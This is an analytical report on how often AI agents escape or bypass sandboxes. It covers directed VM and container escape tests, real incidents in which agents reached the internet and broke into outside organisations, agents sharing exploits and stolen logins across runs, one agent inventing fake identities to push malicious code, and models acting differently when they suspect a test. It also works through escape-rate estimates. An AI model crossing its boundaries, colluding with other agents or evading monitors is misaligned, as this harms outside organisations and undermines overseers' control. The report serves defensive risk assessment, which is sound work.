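Gains from more reasoning could still follow a curve of the same general shape. AISI and the security company Irregular found that AI agents' success on cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. This is probably because tasks, like flaws, vary enormously in difficulty, so each larger budget lets agents solve only the next group in order of difficulty.

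Even so, exponentially rising costs protect a boundary only if the attacker runs out of money before finding a usable flaw, and the early part of such a curve can be cheap. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens, which would cost less than $3,000 at the price of AISI's most expensive runs.

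Test results also depend on the model's token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and warns that a failure may only mean that the budget ran out. In one simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

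More money doesn't always help, though. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested models on business-logic flaws, which are mistakes in a program's rules rather than in how it handles memory. With a larger budget, the models succeeded in only eight of 139 attempts and left seven of ten tasks unsolved. Five of the eight successes would have fit within the original limits of 20 minutes and $5.

### Defenders have the same tools

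One objection is that the human record may overstate future risk. Flaws like Januscape survived for 16 years because few people were looking, and defenders can now run the same searches as attackers and fix what they find. An escape rate estimated from years when human experts were scarce would then be too high for software that AI has thoroughly checked.

Firefox is the best example of this view. Mozilla fixed 22 flaws found with an earlier Anthropic model and then 271 found with Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it fixed 423 in total, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mozilla argues that when people could find flaws that machines missed, attackers had an advantage because they could spend months of expert work on a single flaw. It says that "the defects are finite" and that defenders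 can finally find them all.

OpenAI says its GPT-6 Cyber model found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167 flaws, 13 of which allowed an escape from the browser's sandbox, according to Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*. Mozilla's own team had found 12 of those 13. These counts don't show whether Firefox is running out of flaws, partly because Mozilla changed how it counts them. The security vendor AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each stronger model exposes flaws that earlier tools couldn't find.

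Finding a flaw protects a machine only once its operator has installed the fix. Suppose an attacker's model could find ten flaws in a boundary. The number still open depends on how many of them defenders find first and how many of those fixes reach the machine:

| Share that defenders find first | Share of those fixes installed | Flaws still open, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6% | 9.5 |
| 90% | 80% | 2.8 |
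| 99% | 99% | 0.2 |

An attacker may need only one flaw, so the objection holds only if both shares are close to 100% and developers remove flaws faster than new code adds them.

In open-source software generally, repairs lag far behind the discovery of flaws. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes a study of 1,596 flaws that Anthropic reported to developers over about nine weeks. The search found about 25 verified flaws a day, while developers made about 1.5 credited repairs a day. About 6% of the flaws had a fix when the researchers checked, though developers may have fixed others without announcing it. The study estimates that companies need three to five months from the private report to install a fix.

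Security work is now limited more by people's time than by the ability to find flaws. Pesoli and Errico (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, expect review and release work to become the scarce resource. 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*, reports that Firefox's developers spend 27% of their engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier. Hurried patches may also have caused outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator, according to Hendrix and Faler (2026) in *Bugmageddon?*.

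Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* argues that defenders will have the advantage if AI also helps them write, test and install patches faster. Otherwise attackers can keep exploiting flaws until the patches are installed. Faster installation doesn't help against attacks that come before the patch, and these are common. The security firm Mandiant estimates that exploitation begins an average of seven days before the patch is released (Czarniak, 2026, *Demystifying AI Exploits*).

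A company that runs AI agents is in a better position than most software users because it can choose a small hypervisor, turn off optional features, pay for its own searches for flaws and install fixes the same day. The duplicate reports that annoy Torvalds suggest that defenders using the same model as an attacker will find many of the same flaws. If defenders maintain a boundary this well, an escape rate based on past human attacks could easily be too high.

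The objection is weakest when a laboratory tests a new model that is more capable than any available to outside defenders, because those defenders have searched the boundary for flaws only with weaker tools. The laboratory could have the new model search for flaws before relying on the boundary to contain it. But the laboratory would have to contain the model during the search, and the search would help only if the model reported what it found.

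## What does the record of AI agents add?

In 2026, several organisations tested how well AI agents could escape sandboxes. Others discovered, sometimes months later, that models had attacked real companies during tests of something else. These unplanned cases show what agents did when nobody had told them to escape, but it is much harder to calculate a rate from them than from the directed tests.

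### Tests on containers

Marchand and colleagues had an expert grade the 18 tasks in SandboxEscapeBench from 1 to 5 by how long a professional familiar with container escapes would need. Level 1 tasks would take under ten minutes and level 5 tasks an hour or two. All six tasks at levels 1 and 2 rely on unsafe settings, so solving them is a bypass. All five tasks at levels 4 and 5 rely on published flaws, as do five of the seven at level 3.

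In the original results, each run had a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did well at levels 1 and 2, succeeded in 40% of runs at level 3, and failed every run at levels 4 and 5. Each model tried each of the five tasks at levels 4 and 5 five times. With 25 failures in 25 runs, the 95% upper bound on each model's success rate at those two levels is about 11%.

That bound was soon out of date. Opus 4.5 had come out in November 2025, and in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which solved every task at least once in five tries. Mythos Preview had 40 times the token budget, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a better model. But three other new models with the same larger budget each failed about a third of their 90 runs, while Mythos Preview failed 14.

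In all 14 of those failures, the model crashed its own sandbox while attempting an exploit. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention and end the agent's access. Mythos Preview's success rate is 84% if the crashed runs count as failures and 100% if they are left out.

Other failures may reflect unwillingness more than inability. GPT-5.2 stopped before its budget ran out in 92% of its failed runs. It succeeded in 27% of all runs, compared with 50% for the older GPT-5, and Marchand and colleagues could not identify the cause. If a model stops because it has doubts about the task, its score understates what it could do.

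Models also found four ways out that the researchers hadn't planned. Two relied on default login details that still worked on the host, which makes them bypasses, and two used a kernel flaw other than the intended one. The researchers closed these routes, but an operator who made a similar oversight might not discover it until an agent had exploited it.

The 18 tasks include no hypervisor escapes and use only planted weaknesses, so a model that solves them all could still fail to escape an up-to-date container or a VM.

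### Tests on virtual machines

Dinaburg, of the security company Trail of Bits, gave OpenAI's GPT 5.6-Cyber a harder target, a KVM virtual machine on a Linux development computer. The agent had to read a file on the host. Each time it succeeded, Dinaburg updated the host and let the agent try again.

| State of the host | What the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some updates missing | Januscape, public for a few weeks | Host crashed after about an hour |
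| All updates that the Linux distribution offered | A known flaw, plus a bug that developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem | Escape |
| VM software rebuilt from the newest source code | Three zero-days and one flaw whose fix had not reached the host | Escape |

Dinaburg counts all three rounds as successes for the agent, including the crash, and has "no doubt" that more work would have produced a clean escape. Marchand and colleagues would have counted the crash as a failure, making the score two out of three.

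The set-up helped the agent. The agent ran outside the VM and logged in to it, so it would not lose its work when the VM crashed. It could download code and research papers, and Dinaburg rebooted the host when necessary. The host ran with some processor protections turned off. An agent confined to a VM in the usual way might have had only one chance, since crashing the host would have ended its run and alerted the operator.

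Three rounds on one computer can't give a precise success rate, and people who run similar trials without an escape have less reason to publish them. Even so, the last round is strong evidence that this model could find new flaws in current VM software. The agent worked for roughly 12 hours at a stretch with very little guidance, whereas human specialists often need weeks or months to develop an escape. The result applies less directly to microVMs. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) notes that Firecracker provided some containment, although vulnerabilities remained.

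OpenAI ran a much larger campaign in the autumn. After one of its most capable models reached the internet on September 20, the company paused training of those models and set teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents worked on isolated copies of those systems, with access to code and configuration details, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*. Their goals included reaching an outside server and crossing internal security boundaries.

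The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) reports that the agents found VM escapes. They also found many ways to reach the internet without one. After the July incident at Hugging Face, OpenAI had cut most connections between its training systems and the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company as saying that its agents found flaws in "almost every one of these services".

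OpenAI also said it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company made repairs and resumed training on October 1.

The campaign shows that agents can find VM escapes in systems that a leading laboratory had just strengthened. It doesn't provide a success rate, because the published descriptions list kinds of weakness but not the number of attempts or the computing power used. Some tests also didn't require the agent to cross the boundary. In one, the agent started from a host that the testers treated as already compromised. A contained agent would usually know less about its surroundings than these agents did, although it could learn a lot by exploring.

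### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had reached Hugging Face by way of the package server. The technical report that OpenAI published on August 26 traces the trouble back to May:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet through the package server and fails |
| May 12 | Another agent leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a file |
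| May 26 | Agents have reached the internet through the server, and around this time an internal team notices some of the activity |
| June 27 | An alert leads staff to agents' activity on the server, and they let the evaluation continue |
| July 4–7 | The server fails under the agents' activity, OpenAI repairs it, and evaluations resume |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access |
| July 9 | Two agents separately take control of the VM that runs their sandbox |
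| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 19 | Another alert starts the investigation that links the events |

OpenAI took 11 days to detect the July internet access, or 54 days counting from the access in May. But an internal team had noticed disallowed internet access almost as soon as it began, and the people who handled the July outage didn't know what that team's observations meant. Most of the delay came from working out what the agents had done. By then, Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and disclosed it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible.

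The August report also makes the incident harder to classify. The sandboxes were containers, so an agent that controlled the surrounding VM had got out of its container, although OpenAI's account of July 9 doesn't specify whether a flaw or a setting let it out. On July 19, agents clearly escaped a different container by using a known kernel flaw. Neither event gave the agents access to the internet. On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect from the VM, and the agent then went through the package server. The route to the internet was still a bypass, but a tally of container escapes should include at least one from this incident and possibly three.

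The agents were trying to solve a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym and looked for the answers on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises. Those 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed in their notes to one another. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up (0.93 ÷ 198 compared with 0.07 ÷ 700). Agents were also more likely to join in when they had larger reasoning budgets. An operator could probably reduce attempts a good deal by removing impossible tasks, without changing the sandbox.

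### Why 3 in 141,006 is not an escape rate

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity evaluations for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In three incidents, a model had reached the internet and broken into the systems of a real organisation.

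None of the three incidents in Claude's 141,006 runs was an escape. All three happened in test environments from an outside company, Irregular, and those environments had an open internet connection because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but they found the open connection and used it, without any boundary failing. The incidents therefore don't show that Claude escapes about once in 47,000 runs (141,006 divided by 3).

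The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 ÷ 141,006 for zero escapes in 141,006 attempts, which is coincidentally also about one in 47,000. That calculation is no better, because the attempts counted would have to be attempts to escape, and the models were trying to solve exercises.

One in 47,000 is still a misleading estimate of how often Claude breaks into real companies, because the runs didn't all have the same chance of leading to a break-in. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which were repeats of one exercise whose fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. A run without an open internet connection couldn't have produced such an incident. If only 1,000 of the 141,006 runs had one, the rate among those runs would be 6 in 1,000, or 0.6%.

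The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models with internet access deliberately left open. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent invented fake identities to persuade a software developer to accept malicious code. AISI says that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unauthorised action, and did so in 21% of its 43 runs.

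AISI's overall rate of 8% is about 1,900 times Anthropic's rate of 6 in 141,006. The rates differ partly because AISI counted less serious actions, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted successful break-ins. AISI's exercise was also hard, and faulty instructions in some runs led agents to think they couldn't solve it without going out of bounds.

In a later assessment, Anthropic reported that its first search had also missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access. This scan found the same four incidents, which comprised seven runs, and no others as serious.

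The available counts give very different rates:

| Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search | 1 in 47,000 |
| 6 runs | The same 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| 4 incidents | 481 million transcripts in the wider scan | 1 in 120 million |
| 7 runs | 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 10 runs | 122 AISI runs with the internet open | 1 in 12 |

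None of these figures is an escape rate. Most of the transcripts behind the figure that looks most reassuring, one in 120 million, probably came from models that had neither an open connection nor any reason to look for one.

The wider scan found all four known incidents, which is some evidence that it didn't miss many. But a scan with a 47% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴). Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the scan, so an incident unlike them could have been easier to miss.

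### How often the way out was a bypass

OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also reached the internet from one of Irregular's test environments, where one of them attacked a real website. With that case and the one from September, there are eight publicly described incidents here in which agents went beyond their tests or training tasks:

| Incidents | Way to the internet | Boundary that failed |
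|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Flaws in a permitted package server | At least one container, but not on the way to the internet |
| Four Anthropic incidents at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | None |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | Connection left open by mistake | None |
| AISI's evaluation | Connection deliberately open | None |
| OpenAI's training run of September 20 | Misconfigured internal service | None |

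In all eight incidents, the agent reached the internet through a bypass. Five of them took place in environments from the same testing company, so the incidents are not independent. Counting causes instead of incidents gives four bypasses out of four.

Press coverage often blurs the distinction between an escape and the use of an open connection. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) covers the three incidents that Anthropic had found by July, all of which involved an open connection. An analyst who collected escapes by searching headlines would wrongly count all three.

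Anthropic's checks of its own systems fit the pattern. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company searched recent evaluations in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach something outside. The company did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

In all eight cases the agents bypassed the boundaries, which is good evidence that containment most often fails through open paths. This is weak evidence that the boundaries are strong, because the agents rarely needed to attack them. When OpenAI's testers told agents to look for weaknesses in the boundaries as well, the agents found VM escapes.

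### How often models try

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports a test that gives some idea of how often agents try to get out. Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, in more than 1,800 scenarios, and measured how often they used files or login credentials from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
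|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Because the sandbox was deliberately weak, these figures mostly measure how often the models try to get out. They suggest that training can greatly change this attempt rate, since Mythos 5.2 crossed the boundary about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding flaws, so the attempt rate can fall while the share of attempts that succeed rises. If Mythos 5 succeeded in 5% of its attempts on some stronger boundary, it would get out in about 2% of runs (0.39 × 0.05). A model that tried in 3.1% of runs would get out equally often if 63% of its attempts succeeded.

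Even at this low rate, Mythos 5.2 would have a 96% chance of crossing the line at least once if an operator ran it through 100 independent scenarios like these.

The rate also depends on the test. When Anthropic recreated the most serious of its incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. Mythos 5.1 had a lower rate than Mythos 5 in both tests, but both models had higher rates in the recreated incident than in the weakened sandbox. An operator could therefore rely on such results more for choosing between models than for predicting how often a model will try to get out.

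Mythos 5.2 stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. If it behaves better when it suspects a test, 3.1% underestimates the rate in real work. Anthropic is similarly cautious about its simulations, in which models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

### How the AI incidents were selected

Like the known human exploits, the known AI incidents are not a random sample. Some of the selection makes agents look more dangerous than they would be in ordinary use. All the incidents at Irregular and AISI, and the break-in at Hugging Face, happened in tests where the models' task was to hack something and some of the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic notes that such tests reward persistence and creative ways around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

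The safeguards probably matter a lot. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often models attacked systems outside the exercise. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than 100-fold when the models ran with the instructions and supporting software of the public ChatGPT product. A rate from the July evaluation would therefore be far too high an estimate for an ordinary customer, though it might be about right for a laboratory that tests its next model in the same way.

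Other selection effects hide incidents. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January, but nobody outside the company heard of any of them until the end of July. Anthropic searched for incidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and OpenAI connected its agents to a break-in only after Hugging Face had announced it. A chart of incidents by publication date would show a sudden increase in the summer of 2026, although the main change that July was that the companies were looking harder.

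Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its July report, and neither had noticed the break-in. These incidents might never have become public if Anthropic had not reviewed its transcripts.

Disclosure was also largely up to the companies. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul, discloses flaw* (The Straits Times) reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Only a handful of cases have detailed public accounts. The others may be minor, and many probably involved no sandbox failure, but outsiders can't check. A laboratory that never searched its transcripts would have no incidents to report and could look safer than one that searched 481 million of them.

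AI laboratories can keep a full transcript of what an agent did and search it again months later. In August, Anthropic found an incident from January this way. Human attackers rarely leave such a complete record, so the share of incidents that eventually comes to light could be much higher for AI agents than for human break-ins, if laboratories keep the transcripts and publish what they find.

### Which expectations held up

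The prediction that attackers take the easiest route held up well. On September 20, the agent's task was to identify the author of a blog post. It tried the search tool it had been given, then tried to reach ordinary search engines, and only then found the misconfigured service. It used that service to put questions to a public chatbot, so it didn't need to attack the sandbox itself.

Known flaws mattered for agents as they do for human attackers. GPT 5.6-Cyber relied on them in the first two rounds of Dinaburg's trial, and OpenAI's agents used a recently published one to escape a container on July 19. Better patching would have stopped that escape and made Dinaburg's trial harder for the model from the start, but it would not have stopped the zero-day attacks.

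The confidence in VMs was partly justified. Breaking out of one took more work than solving the easier container tasks, and all eight incidents can be explained without a VM escape. But by August it was clear that an agent could get out of a VM, even though the scarcity of public escapes had suggested otherwise. In July, the OpenAI engineer Abhishek Bhardwaj had also expected the virtualisation layer to be the only remaining way out, according to The Stack, but OpenAI's agents had a connection to the package server. OpenAI has since required microVMs for all workloads in the affected research environment and removed the package server from it.

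Expectations about motive were less accurate. The agent that attacked the package server on May 8 was completing a spreadsheet. The task linked to files on the internet, which the agent couldn't reach, and this gave it a reason to look for a way out. It had seemed reasonable to assume that an agent working on a spreadsheet would have no use for the outside world.

Little in the human record suggested that agents on separate tasks would work together. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents also found 14 working Hugging Face logins and posted them where agents in other runs could use them. Other agents repeated a break-in method that one agent had discovered. Calculations that treat each run as an independent attempt can therefore be badly wrong, because one success may make many later runs much more likely to succeed.

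Detection was slow even when agents did little to hide their actions. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had tried to conceal what it did in the four incidents, and each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of activity. The company still learned of the incidents only when it reviewed the transcripts, up to seven months later.

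## Which base rates can be defended, and how would one be computed?

None of the published counts for AI agents is an escape rate, so operators who want one will probably have to compute it themselves. A defensible rate applies to a named configuration and a defined kind of attempt. It should come with a record of the effort spent, an account of how cases got into the sample, and an expiry date.

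### What makes a rate defensible

The configuration includes the version, the settings and the installed fixes, and the result can depend on any of them. Dinaburg also had GPT 5.6-Cyber attack Firecracker. The model crashed the host through kernel flaws that developers had already fixed upstream, but it didn't escape in the time it had. A single success rate for "VMs" would average this failure with the same model's successes against an ordinary KVM set-up and be wrong for both.

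Testers have to decide before the first trial where the agent starts, what it must reach and how to score a crash. Changing only how crashes were scored moved Mythos Preview's result from 84% to 100%. In the longer runs by Marchand and colleagues, crashes typically happened about 11% of the way through. Restarting the machine after each crash, as Dinaburg did, would have left the agent plenty of time to try again.

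Effort belongs in the record because failures on a small budget are weak evidence about an agent with a large one.

An account of selection should include trials that went unpublished because their results seemed uninteresting. If ten laboratories each run 300 trials and only one trial ends in an escape, the escape rate is 1 in 3,000. But if only the laboratory with the escape publishes its results, readers see a rate of 1 in 300.

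A base rate stops being valid when the model or the boundary changes, or when someone publishes a new exploit. Models went from solving roughly 10% of Cybench, an older set of hacking exercises, to solving 82% in about 18 months. A new model solved every task in SandboxEscapeBench about two months after it was published. An operator could reasonably treat a rate as valid until the next model release or host update, whichever comes first.

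### How the sources compare

By these conditions, the available evidence ranks roughly as follows, with the best at the top:

| Source | What it can bound | What it can't bound |
|---|---|---|
| Directed tests with the same or a stronger AI model | The success rate per attempt, from above, at the tested budget | How often agents try; what a later model can do |
| Funded expert teams on the same patched target | How much skilled work failed to break it, or was enough to | The success rate, because few teams take part |
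| An operator's own audits | Misconfiguration and patch delay on its own machines | Attacks through unknown flaws |
| Contests and bounties | The price of one working exploit, roughly and from above | How many people searched and gave up |
| Counts of escapes in real attacks | The number of escapes, from below | Anything from above |

Directed tests come first because they use the attacker and the boundary the operator cares about, and because the tester counts failed attempts. Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to run something close to a directed test before they test its unreleased models. The model first studies the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. The purpose is to find holes, but evaluators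 who also logged the number of attempts and the budget for each would have most of the data needed to compute a rate.

A stronger model's failures to escape give an upper bound on a weaker model's escape rate only if the stronger model is better at escaping in particular. This can't be assumed, because newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks. The stronger model must also keep trying, since one that gives up early, as GPT-5.2 often did, makes the boundary look more secure than it is.

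Expert teams may find kinds of flaw that a model would miss, and they can spend months on one target. But there are never many teams, and even if five independent ones all failed, the 95% upper bound on the next team's chance of success would be 45%. It makes more sense to report such a result as effort ("four people worked on this version for three months without success") than as a percentage.

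An operator's own audits rank third only because they can't reveal unknown flaws. They are the best source for bypasses, which is how all eight incidents described earlier reached the internet. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems ranging from tasks a model could cheat on to misconfigurations. Most of these problems were probably not open paths to the outside, so 10% isn't a bypass rate, but it does suggest that an operator shouldn't assume its own faults are rare before checking.

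A contest win or a paid bounty proves that one version can be broken. Known escapes in real attacks give a minimum for the total number of escapes, and a minimum of zero or one a year is compatible with almost any success rate.

### Why none of them supports "practically never"

If "practically never" means less than one expected escape in ten years, then at 1,000 attempts a month the escape rate must be below 1 in 120,000. By the rule of three, the operator would need to observe 360,000 failed escape attempts in a row to support that claim. If each attempt cost $700, as the search behind PwnEscape did, the tests would cost $252 million and would have to be repeated for the next model.

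Anthropic describes a similar difficulty in testing models for harmful answers. A way around a model's safeguards might fail thousands of times in an evaluation and then work after a million tries in real use.

Anthropic's researchers tried to predict failures after release by extrapolating from the relatively few they could observe beforehand. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, the method usually predicts too many failures, which is the safer error. But it can predict too few when the evaluation leaves out a rare kind of case in which the model often fails.

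Something like that seems to have happened before Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a hacking exercise that was unsolvable within its scope and contained signs of both simulation and reality. A forecast based on the tests it did run could have been precise but far too low.

### A worked estimate

An operator runs 10,000 agent tasks a month, each in its own VM. The operator takes the model it plans to use and tells it to escape from an up-to-date copy of the host. Each attempt gets at least as much time and money as a real task. After 300 attempts, the model hasn't escaped.

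All the inputs here are assumptions, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple:

| Assumed input | Value | How an operator could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 10,000 | Its own logs |
| Directed attempts, all failed | 300 | Its own tests |
| Tasks that lead to an escape attempt | 0.1% or 10% | Monitoring of real tasks |
| Sandboxes with an open path | 0.5% | Audits of randomly chosen sandboxes |
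| Chance that an agent misuses an open path | 10% | Tests with a path left open on purpose |
| Escape flaws fixed upstream each year | 4 | Developers' announcements |
| Days to install a fix | 7 | Update logs |
| Success rate against a known flaw | 50% | Tests on an unpatched host |

The calculation itself is short:

**escapes a month = tasks × share that lead to an attempt × success rate per attempt**

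If all 300 escape attempts in a test fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3 ÷ 300, or 1%. Suppose a system runs 10,000 tasks a month. If 0.1% of tasks lead to an attempt, there are 10 attempts a month and at most 0.1 expected escapes, or about one every ten months. If 10% of tasks lead to an attempt, there are 1,000 attempts a month and at most 10 expected escapes. The true number may be zero, since a perfect boundary would also have produced 300 failures.

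#### The attempt rate

Real models differ even more widely than a range from 0.1% to 10%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation built from the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards of the public product, attempted this in 56% of tests. Astra, a newer and more capable model, never attempted it. The upper bound on Astra's rate depends on the number of tests. With 100 tests, it would be 3%, which would allow up to 300 attempts a month if the model did 10,000 similar tasks a month.

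A single run is a poor guide to a model's tendencies. In one of the Anthropic incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

An operator can measure the rate of attempts on its own tasks. Anthropic has built a monitor that flags attempts to probe or escape a test environment as they happen, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The flags could be used to count attempts if someone also checks a sample of unflagged runs for misses. If a full check of 2,000 runs found two attempts, the estimated rate would be 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 0.36%. At the top of that interval, the ceiling on escapes would be nearly 0.4 a month instead of 0.1.

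#### Bypasses and late fixes

If 0.5% of sandboxes have an open path, 50 tasks a month run in a sandbox with one. Agents misuse the path in a tenth of those tasks, which adds 5 bypasses a month. Those 5 are 50 times the ceiling on escapes at the low attempt rate and half the ceiling at the high one. The calculation doesn't use the attempt rate, because an agent can go through an open path without setting out to escape, as Claude did at Irregular.

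The average of 5 a month may hide long quiet periods and occasional disasters. One faulty template can open every sandbox built from it. Mistakes can also recur across companies that share a supplier. According to OpenAI, the fictional target in one of Irregular's tests had the same name as a real website, and the same coincidence had led Claude to attack a real company.

Late fixes raise the success rate per attempt. With four escape flaws a year and seven days to install each fix, the host is open to a known flaw for 28 days a year, about 8% of the time. If half of all attempts succeed on those days and at most 1% on the others, the upper bound on the average success rate rises to 4.8%. Installing every fix within a day would lower it to 1.5%.

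#### A stronger model

When the operator switches to a more capable model, the 300 failures no longer put a ceiling on the success rate. Until the operator repeats the tests, the only ceiling is 100%, which means up to 10 escapes a month at the low attempt rate and 1,000 at the high one. Hardly anyone would expect a rate close to 100%, but a lower ceiling needs evidence about the new model.

The new model may also try to escape less often. If only 0.01% of tasks led to an attempt and 20% of attempts succeeded, the operator could expect 0.2 escapes a month, twice the low upper limit for the old model. A model much better at escaping could therefore be almost as safe to run, though the operator would be relying far more on its training and less on the VM.

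### When one success makes the next nearly certain

So far the estimate treats each attempt as independent. But copies of one model run on hosts with the same software, so a flaw that one copy can use is available to all of them. Finding the flaw is usually the hard part, and only one copy has to do it.

Marchand and colleagues measured part of this effect by telling two models which weakness each container task had. Claude Opus 4.5 roughly doubled its success rate on the hard tasks and needed far fewer tokens. GPT-5 benefited at small budgets but hardly at all at larger ones. The models still had to build the exploits themselves, so a finished exploit from another agent would probably help more.

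Agents can pass on what they find, as OpenAI's did through shared notes before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reports that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced an exploit in an attack that mostly involved a different model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test run in which another internal model gave itself administrator access using material earlier agents had left, so it didn't have to repeat their work. Some agents read the shared notes and refused to take part, so a shared exploit doesn't lead to an attempt in every task.

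Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the ceiling from the tests, until the first agent escapes. That agent leaves its exploit where others can find it, and later attempts succeed 90% of the time. If 1,000 agents try one after another in a month, the first success comes after about 100 attempts on average, and about 810 of the remaining 900 agents then succeed. This raises the ceiling from 10 escapes a month to about 810, although the boundary and the model are the same. With 10 attempts a month, it rises from 0.1 to 0.5, because few agents are left to use the exploit.

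The 300 directed attempts would not have revealed this if the tester wiped the machines after each attempt. Their 1% ceiling applies to an agent that starts with nothing left by its predecessors.

The number of escapes then depends mostly on how soon the operator notices the first. A thousand attempts a month is about 33 a day. If the operator takes 11 days, as OpenAI did to detect the internet access in July, there is time for about 330 more escapes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At that speed, only one or two more agents would have time to try. Dinaburg's advice to limit an agent's time and give it a clean environment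 for each use also helps, since it removes places to leave an exploit, but it can't stop a second copy from finding the same exploit itself.

The tests also provide weaker evidence when the attempts are not independent. If the 300 attempts all pursued variations on a few ideas, they might provide only as much evidence as 10 independent ones, and the ceiling on the success rate would be 26%. An operator can reduce the overlap by varying the instructions, tools and starting points, and can roughly estimate what remains by reading the transcripts and counting the different approaches the model tried.

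### Which input moves the answer most

Each row below changes one thing in the basic estimate. The escape figures are upper bounds, and the bypass figure is an expected number to be added to them.

| Change | Events a month if 0.1% of tasks lead to an attempt | If 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 10 |
| Fixes take seven days to install | 0.5 | 48 |
| The 300 tests are worth only 10 | 2.6 | 260 |
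| Agents share the first working exploit | 0.5 | 810 |
| New model, not yet tested | 10 | 1,000 |
| Bypasses through open paths | 5 | 5 |

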